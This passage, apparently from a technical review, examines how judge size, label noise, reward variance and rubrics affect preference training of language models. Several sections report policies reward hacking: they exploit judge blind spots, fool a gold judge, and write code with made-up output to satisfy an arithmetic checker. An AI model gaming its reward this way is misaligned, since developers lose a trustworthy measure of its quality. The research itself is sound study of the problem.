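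The Olmo 3 results also qualify Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that good SFT data can make preference training unnecessary, because they show that preference training can still help when more SFT doesn't. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo 3 Think worse, but DPO on the same answers paired with weaker ones, which required no judge, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.1 to 72.7.

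Olmo 3 still used judges for part of its training. For the version without long reasoning, its developers combined pairs labeled by the size rule with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other. In the later reinforcement learning stage, Qwen3 32B scored chat answers from 0 to 1 with its reasoning mode turned off.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with DPO on Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs, which were made without a judge. This training at first made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, and it improved the model only after the developers switched off two mechanisms that spread work across the parts of the network. Apertus 1.5, also released in 2026, used a judge with 27 billion parameters during training and a much larger one for its fixed dataset. Across these releases, some developers did without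 a judge, but every judge of known size has at least 27 billion parameters.

### Is the flat curve due to size or training?

Judge size seems to matter least among judges with 70 billion parameters or more, at least when they label answers from models of varied quality. This is probably because the pairs were easy enough for all of them. In support of this, the size rule did as well as GPT-4o on Geng and colleagues' benchmarks without using the text of the answers. Training for the task can't explain the similar results, because all five Tülu 3 judges were general models that followed a prompt.

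Below that range, training for the task probably explains why some small judges compete with GPT-4-class models. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters, trained by Liu and colleagues, agreed with Chatbot Arena voters about as often as GPT-4o did with only a prompt. Size may still matter among trained judges. When one model wrote all the answers, policies trained on ArmoRM's preferences scored several points higher than those tron the smaller PairRM's. Whether ArmoRM's advantage came from its size or its training data is unknown, because nobody in these studies trained judges of both sizes on the same data and compared the resulting policies with one trained on GPT-4's labels.

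## Why can an inaccurate judge still train a good policy?

Training combines thousands of labels, so a judge's scattered mistakes partly cancel out, and a judge that is often wrong can still improve a policy. But the harm also depends on which pairs the judge mislabels, which is why Tao and Li's policy did well with their judge's errors and badly with the same number of random errors.

### If errors were random

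Suppose a judge gets each label wrong with probability e, whatever the answers contain. Let g be the change that a correctly labeled pair makes to the policy. In the first step of DPO, reversing the label exactly reverses the change, so a wrong label contributes −g. The average change per pair is

(1 − e) × g + e × (−g) = (1 − 2e) × g

If two of every ten labels are wrong, they cancel out two of the correct ones, leaving 60% of the training signal that fully correct labels would give. The signal still points in the right direction as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

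A weaker signal matters because pairs are noisy even when the labels are perfect. Each pair pulls the policy partly in its own direction, and only what the pulls have in common is useful. Over n labels, the useful part adds up to n × (1 − 2e), while the random part grows only with √n. Their ratio is therefore proportional to √n × (1 − 2e), and keeping it constant takes

1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels as a perfect judge would need. Here is the result for the agreement rates of the three PaLM 2 judges that Lee and colleagues tested on summaries:

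| Judge | Agreement rate | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Labels needed to replace one correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 0.560 | 3.2 |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 0.476 | 4.4 |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 0.254 | 15.5 |

By this estimate, XS needs almost five times as many labels as L. For the 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset, XS's labels would be as useful as about 5,900 correct ones, and L's as useful as about 28,900. This could partly explain why the policies trained on the two sets of labels were so close in quality. If 6,000 correct labels are nearly enough to learn what makes a good short summary, another 23,000 won't add much.

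Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a formal version of this result. They change the DPO loss to

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

With 40% of labels flipped, this is three times the loss for the given label minus twice the loss for the opposite one. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. For a simplified type of policy with d parameters, trained on n pairs that cover the possible answers well, they prove that the policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most an amount proportional to

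1 / (1 − 2e) × √(d / n)

Holding that amount fixed gives the factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)² again. The proof assumes that the developer knows e. It doesn't cover ordinary DPO, which also learns preferences that are too weak. For example, if 40% of labels are flipped, an answer that should win 95% of the time appears to win only 59% of the time.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, with 40% of the 10,000 labels flipped. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 with clean labels but 0.88 with the noisy ones, while the corrected loss reached 0.99 with the noisy ones. By the formula, the 10,000 noisy labels were equivalent to only 400 correct ones, which was evidently enough for such an easy task.

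### Human labels contain errors too

The table assumes that every human label is correct. Suppose instead that people pick the better answer with probability q and the judge picks it with probability j, and that their errors are independent. Then

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2q − 1) × (2j − 1)

If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, (2q − 1)² is 0.5, and the numbers in the last column of the table halve to about 1.6, 2.2 and 7.8. XS still needs almost five times as many labels as L, because human errors shrink every judge's measured signal by the same factor. Halving is probably too large a correction, since Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the annotator was confident.

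Some estimates of human error are much higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Tao and Li used, are noisy. If those errors were random, even a perfect judge would match only 61% of the labels. But the reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels from two parts of the same dataset predicted 76.0% of held-out labels for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow patterns that a model can learn.

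### Adding errors on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them deliberately. They sampled pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter SFT model and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label the better answer in each pair. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the SFT model on them with DPO, and had the same reward model compare its answers from before and after DPO. The reward model defined both the correct labels and the final score, so human error played no part.

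On both tasks, summaries and helpful conversation, a few wrong labels did little harm. Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Policies still beat the SFT model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but training made them worse at 50%, where labels carry no information.

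The formula for random errors gives a similar curve. Replacing one correct label takes 1.6 labels at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. L and S disagreed with people on 22% and 26% of pairs, a range where additional errors add few labels to that number. XS disagreed on 37%, close to where the number rises steeply. Replacing XS with S should therefore help more than replacing S with L. In Guo and colleagues' live-judging experiment, however, the step from S to L usually brought the larger gain, so random errors can't be the whole explanation.

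Reward models also tolerate a lot of label noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 72.2% with three quarters replaced. It fell to 53.2%, barely above guessing, only when every label was random.

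### Mistakes on close calls

A real judge makes more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and those mistakes cost less. If the quality gap between the answers in each pair is known, the share of the quality signal that survives in the judge's labels is

1 − 2e × (average gap on wrongly labeled pairs / average gap on all pairs)

If the errors are random, the ratio in parentheses is 1, which gives 1 − 2e again. For Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter judge, the ratio was only about 0.24, so its labels kept most of the signal. By the same rough estimate as before, it would take 1.5 of these labels to replace one correct label, compared with 22 if the errors had been random.

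Gao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They flipped labels at random, and also simulated two kinds of judge that make most of their mistakes on close pairs. One was more likely to choose the better answer when the gap in quality was larger, and the other added random noise to each answer's score before comparing them. At the same error rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same damage. Gao and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the error rate, not the type of error.

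The high error rates may be part of the reason. A simulated judge of this kind is never wrong more than half the time on any pair, so an overall error rate of 40% means it is nearly guessing on most pairs, not just those where the responses are similar in quality. The studies also differ in what counts as an error. Gao and colleagues' original labels were correct by definition, while some of the disagreements in Tao and Li's data were probably the annotators' mistakes.

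Another experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that it matters where the errors fall. They dropped pairs with a small quality gap before training. With a suitable cutoff, this improved the policy when errors clustered on close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help when errors were random, because they were just as common among the remaining pairs. A developer would find this harder, because Gao and colleagues measured the gaps with the same reward model that had defined the correct labels.

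### Consistent mistakes

More labels can't fix a mistake that the judge makes every time. If b is the judge's consistent bias and s² is the random variation of a single label, the average squared error after n labels is

b² + s² / n

Collecting more labels shrinks only the second term. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. The policy may learn this habit imperfectly from 1,000 pairs, but it will learn it well from 100,000.

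Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and consistent mistakes in a simpler setting. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal arithmetic, and built mistakes into the program that marked each answer right or wrong. Accepting 20% of wrong answers at random, or rejecting half of the right ones, slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Consistently rejecting right answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models stopped using that format.

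Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the program accepted any answer close to the correct one, learning stalled after about 50 steps because almost every answer earned full reward. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up output, and their true scores fell nearly to zero. The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, since one pattern of mistakes caused a collapse while another with strictly more mistakes caused only a plateau.

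These were right-or-wrong verdicts on arithmetic, and the models could discover the program's weaknesses by trial and error. A policy trained on a fixed set of labeled pairs has less chance to do that. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that even random errors lower the final result when training has a fixed budget and a KL penalty.

Asking the judge again doesn't remove its consistent mistakes either. If the errors in any two votes on a pair have a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth about

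n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge, so ten votes are worth little more than one. Different judges help more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Lee and colleagues even lost accuracy by averaging. When they sampled 16 lines of reasoning from PaLM 2 L for each order of the summaries and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, possibly because random sampling produced worse reasoning.

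### Better labels, a less accurate reward model

Lee and colleagues compared labels from two prompts. The plain prompt only asked which summary was better. The detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and had the judge explain its reasoning before choosing. The set of labels that agreed more with human judgments produced a less accurate reward model but a better policy.

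| Measure | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement rate | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Policy preferred in direct comparison | 41% | 59% |
| The same, corrected for length | 45% | 55% |

The small difference in agreement can't easily explain why the detailed prompt's policy was better. If the errors were random, the plain prompt would need only 15% more labels to make up for its lower agreement rate. The two prompts may have led to different kinds of mistakes, or one training run may have gone better by chance.

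The reward model's accuracy may have been misleading because the test used summaries from an old dataset, while reinforcement learning depends on how the model scores the policy's new summaries. The judge may also have given more decisive verdicts after writing out its reasoning. A reward model trained on such verdicts might score good and bad summaries further apart, even if it ranked fewer of them correctly.

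### Why the size of the score gap matters

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from how an answer's reward compares with the average reward for its answers to the same prompt. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.49 has the order right but gives the policy little reason to change. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance,

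½ × average of [r(A) − r(B)]²

where A and B are two answers that the policy gives to the same prompt. They prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times as long.

To test this, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several reward models, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. Some of the reward models had learned from pairs of the policy's own answers and others from pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances.

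| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores were squeezed close together, improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

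The negative correlation for accuracy partly reflects the artificial perfect model, which was designed to have low variance. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could then fall as the policy exploited their errors. In a separate test with public reward models, training on the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best policies.

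Position bias in a small prompted judge leaves many of its averaged labels near 50%, which could cause low reward variance. Razin and colleagues didn't test this. Rescaling the rewards could fix part of the problem.

Some errors can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, training on the true rewards makes it concentrate on the mediocre answer first, and it can take a very long time to shift to the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives make little difference either way.

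Shang and colleagues also trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models for each. They designed a version of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless, and it usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

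A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it can pick the best of several answers, but not to how well it can train a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This makes sense because the choice depends only on which answer gets the highest score, not on how far apart the scores are.

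Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse policies. But those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preference data (60.3 on average over nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training). By comparison, increasing a reward model from 8 to 70 billion parameters had raised its score by only about 3 points.

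A high score can also be misleading when comparing the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among these models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score mattered less than whether the reward model and the policy came from the same starting model. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had some of the highest scores, but they often failed to improve the Tülu policy, even though both models descend from the same Llama base. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. A developer who replaces a small reward model with a larger, higher-scoring one from another source could therefore get a worse policy.

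## Does judge size matter more when the judge scores answers during training?

Judge size can matter more when the judge scores answers during training, because the policy gets many chances to find answers that the judge overrates. A larger judge usually delays the policy's exploitation of these errors but doesn't prevent it. Other choices can matter more than size, such as whether the judge reasons before it scores and whether it uses a list of criteria.

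### Why live judging is a harder test

With a fixed dataset, a judge's blind spots do no harm unless the dataset happens to contain answers that expose them.

In live judging, each round of training makes high-scoring answers more common in the next batch. Suppose a judge gives undeserved points to answers that sound confident. The policy will eventually produce one, receive a high reward and produce more like it. After hundreds of rounds, a scoring mistake that was rare at the start can affect most of the policy's answers.

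Picking answers by score also makes their scores misleading. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a simple case in which a judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error. If both follow a bell curve around zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(error)]

where V is the variance. If the errors have half the variance of quality, two thirds of a high score is real. If the variances are equal, only half of it is. A more accurate judge therefore turns more of the score into quality.

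In this simple case, though, quality never falls as the score rises, so random error can't explain why long training eventually makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the judge becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping.

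### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured this decline with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 90,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model then scored new answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy during reinforcement learning. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while the 6-billion-parameter model's scores rose, peaked and fell, a pattern Gao and colleagues call overoptimization.

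To compare judges, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. This formula fitted the results:

gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a sets how fast the policy improves early on, and b sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce that improvement. (The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.) In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as they got larger. A small judge was therefore almost as useful as a large one while the policy stayed close to its starting point, and size mattered more as the policy moved further away.

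The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, at a distance of exp(a/b − 1), and its value there is b × exp(a/b − 1). Suppose that a is 1. With b at 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. With b at 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, at a distance of 4.5. Lowering b by a fifth therefore raises the peak by about a third and lets the policy move about two thirds further before the gold reward starts to fall. In both cases, under the formula, the policy is back at its starting quality at 2.7 times the peak distance.

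This may help explain why experiments have found different effects of judge size. A run that is short or changes the policy slowly can end before the curves for small and large judges have separated, while a long run will show a wide gap. Choosing the best snapshot also hides part of the difference, because it leaves out the decline in the small judge's policy after its peak.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

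Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers should help more. If a and b stay the same each time, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds adds

b × d × log k

to the final gold reward. The gain is proportional to b, so by this formula small judges benefit most. They didn't test the prediction.

As in the short-story experiment, no people rated the answers, and a larger judge may have done well partly by copying the gold model's quirks.

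### Can more labels make up for a smaller judge?

More labels also protect against overoptimization. When Gao and colleagues trained a 12-million-parameter reward model on datasets of different sizes, larger datasets led to higher gold rewards and less exploitation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, larger reward models generally improved faster. The researchers also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs resist exploitation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

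Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons, M. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a reward model with 70 billion. They didn't train a policy. Each small reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, which is another way of searching for high scores. For all three sizes, the peak gold reward grew in proportion to the increase in

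√(log M)

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises this quantity by 0.41, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by 0.36, so each tenfold increase adds slightly less than the one before. The pattern also held, though a little less closely, when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that the distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point, measured in KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of M. This implies that a developer with few labels should stop training early, however large the judge is. But the proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', which leaves out most of what a large judge has learned about good answers in pretraining.

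Policies trained on fixed labels, without a live judge, can also overoptimize by drifting too far from the labeled answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

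### Direct scoring by a small judge

Live judging also has the advantage of not needing a separate reward model, which can become outdated. Lee and colleagues tested this by having PaLM 2 XS score each new answer directly. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's preferences were used to train a reward model, which then scored the answers. When people compared the two policies' summaries, they preferred those from the directly scored policy 60% of the time, a statistically significant lead.

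The policy trained with direct scoring by PaLM 2 XS reached 74%, compared with 71% for the policy whose reward model learned from PaLM 2 L's labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 66% and 63%. Nobody compared these policies with each other, so the small leads may not be real. Still, replacing the reward model with direct scoring helped at least as much as replacing XS with L.

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to using the judge's scores directly and avoiding an outdated reward model. Another possible reason is that XS scored one answer at a time, which avoided the position bias that affected many of its choices between two summaries.

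This experiment used XS as the direct scorer to save computing power and didn't test L, so it can't show how a larger live judge would have changed the results. In Guo and colleagues' live training with DPO, the larger judge had a big advantage.

### Judges that reason before they score

The most detailed test of judge size in live training is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from researchers at Meta and Yale. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores.

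Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to write out their reasoning first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The reinforcement learning mainly taught them to produce usable output, reducing the share of malformed responses from 5–10% to under 1%. The largest judge that reasoned had 8 billion parameters, because training and scoring took more compute with longer outputs.

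Each judge then scored new answers from three instruction-tuned policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, during up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. The gold judge scored snapshots of each policy on 1,000 separate prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. The gold judge's scores for these policies rose at first and then fell sharply. With larger judges, the gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues' formula predicts, but every policy ended up reward hacking, even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the reward hacking.

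When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges reasoned before scoring, the policies they trained kept earning higher scores from the gold judge. Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then faster. Size still mattered among the reasoning judges, because policies trained by the 1.7-billion-parameter one got worse after their peak, though less severely than those trained by the judge of the same size that didn't reason.

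A judge's prior agreement with gpt-oss-120b poorly predicted these results. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100. On this scale, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the value isn't the percentage of scores that matched.

| Judge | Reasoning before the score | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
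|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | None | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B | Imitation, then practice | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B | Imitation, then practice | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B | Practice only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B | Practice only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, but the policies trained with it ended up with much higher gold scores. The two 4-billion judges in the table were less than a point apart in agreement, yet their policies also ended up with very different gold scores. Judges trained to reason without first imitating gpt-oss-120b failed in the same way as judges that didn't reason at all. Learning to reason like the gold judge therefore seems to have mattered more than reasoning itself.

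The amount of reasoning mattered as well. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion judge on short, medium and long reasoning from gpt-oss-120b:

| Reasoning effort | Agreement with gold judge | Average tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.9 | 43 |
| Medium | 86.0 | 200 |
| High | 89.3 | 982 |

Policies trained by the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially when training started from Qwen2.5-7B, but on average they were worse than those trained by the high-effort judge. The high-effort judge used almost five times as many tokens as the medium-effort judge, and its agreement was only about 3 points higher.

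The result also held when judges chose between two answers. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned matched the gold judge's choice 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for one that didn't, and only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept improving as measured by the gold judge. The researchers tested this on only one policy, because comparing every answer with the others in its group made training take about six times as long.

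The researchers read answers from the Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that its high scores came from answers that fooled gpt-oss-120b. The small judge's win over the 14-billion-parameter judge therefore doesn't show that it trained a more useful model. It had learned to score like gpt-oss-120b, apparently including that model's weaknesses.

This also limits what can be expected of a larger judge. The judge gpt-oss-120b has about 15 times as many parameters as the Llama policy and never scored it during training, but the policy could still exploit a weakness that gpt-oss-120b shared with a much smaller judge.

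### Does a rubric make judge size matter less?

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Usually a strong model writes it before training, and the live judge checks each new answer against it. If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

sum of (w × c) / sum of w

Few studies have tested different judges for scoring answers during training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that such work usually relies on a single judge and treats that choice as a fixed detail. Its own method combines several judges and uses their disagreement as part of the training signal.

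*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did swap judges, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical questions with each of four judges. The judges rated answers from 1 to 10, either with or without seeing the prompt's rubric. The table shows the trained policies' scores, in percent.

| Judge | With rubric | Without rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |
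| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |

Without a rubric, the three Qwen judges produced better policies as they got larger, but with a rubric, the smallest did best. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges by breaking a hard judgment into simple checks. They also say that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the evidence is weak. The four scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, and the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing from rubrics.

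How much a rubric helps probably depends on how much knowledge it contains. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two criteria for an answer about ice. The first requires the answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, and the second requires a scientifically accurate explanation. A judge can check the first by reading the answer, but needs to know the science to check the second. Across four large judges, chance-corrected agreement with a reference judge averaged 0.72 on criteria of the first kind and 0.61 on the second kind, though there were only 59 examples of the second kind.

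Zhang and colleagues wrote their rubrics to be as self-contained as possible, then trained the same 32-billion-parameter policy with three judges. On difficult prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the policy scored 71.9 with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 71.2 with Qwen3-235B and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, up from 68.6 before training. On creative writing and legal questions, the three trained policies were also within 2 points of one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated all of them, which may have favored the policy trained with it as the judge, but that policy never scored highest.

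The smallest judge in that test had 32 billion parameters, and training on these general instructions lasted only 60 steps. A longer run might have revealed a difference between the judges. In the Meta and Yale experiments, rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still ended up reward hacking. A good rubric can supply some of the knowledge a small judge lacks, but it doesn't stop a policy from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

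Much smaller judges can also work with rubrics, and the largest of them isn't always best. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model for written verdicts, and also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether GPT-4o would mark a criterion as met. They then used each of the four classifiers, and the 8-billion model's written verdicts, to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 1. Accuracy in the table is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, as judged by GPT-4o.

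| Judge | Accuracy on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B classifier | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B classifier | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B classifier | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B classifier | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Larger judges were more accurate, but the policy trained with the most accurate judge performed worst. The 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts was far less accurate than the classifier built on the same model, but training with it produced a better policy.

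Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger classifiers gave too many of the policy's answers nearly the same extreme score. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that an accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly if its scores are too close together. If the explanation is right, stricter criteria might restore the larger judges' advantage.

The scores seem to come from one training run per judge, so the exact order of the judges is uncertain. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred answers from the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge over the untrained model's answers on 72 of 100 questions. They didn't compare this policy with the ones trained with larger judges.

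## What happens when the trained model is much larger than its judge?

A judge can improve a policy many times its size. Preference training tends to help larger policies less, but this happens with large judges too, so the size gap may not be the cause. However, a large reward model trained on a small model's preference labels usually ends up little better at judging than the small model.

### Why the gap could matter

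Suppose a judge can tell whether an answer is clear but can't check a proof. A small policy's answers to a question differ mostly in clarity, so the judge usually picks the better one. A large policy writes clearly every time, and its answers differ mainly in whether the proof is right, so the same judge's labels are close to random.

To put numbers on this, split an answer's quality into a part the judge can see and a part it can't, and assume that the two are independent and follow bell curves. Let s be the visible part's share of the variance in quality among the policy's answers. A judge that always picks the answer with the better visible part then picks the better answer overall with probability

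½ + (1/π) × arcsin(√s)

The judge's accuracy is 85% when s is 0.8 and 65% when s is 0.2. It drops by 20 points only because the policy has changed.

When the policy writes the answers being judged, its size affects what the judge has to compare. With a fixed dataset, the judge labels the same pairs whatever the policy's size, so the gap matters only through what a larger policy learns from the labels. A larger policy might copy the judge's mistakes more faithfully than a small one would, but it might also avoid them if pretraining has already taught it what a good answer looks like and the labels only need to steer it toward such answers.

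### How much of the gap can a larger model recover?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested that more hopeful possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people might supervise models smarter than themselves, so they used small models in place of the human supervisors. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

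They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

Suppose the small model predicts people's preferences correctly 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%. A student that reaches 61% has a PGR of 1/10, or 10%. One that reaches 65% has a PGR of 50%.

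The tests covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak labelers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labelers, over 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
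| Preference data | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

On preference data, the student was only slightly more accurate than the small model that labeled its data. Recovery was poor even when the two models were fairly close in size, so the size gap can't be the main reason.

When the gap was large, the student's accuracy on human labels often rose at first, then fell well before the student had seen all the data once, apparently because it had begun to learn the small model's errors. Stopping training at the peak raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

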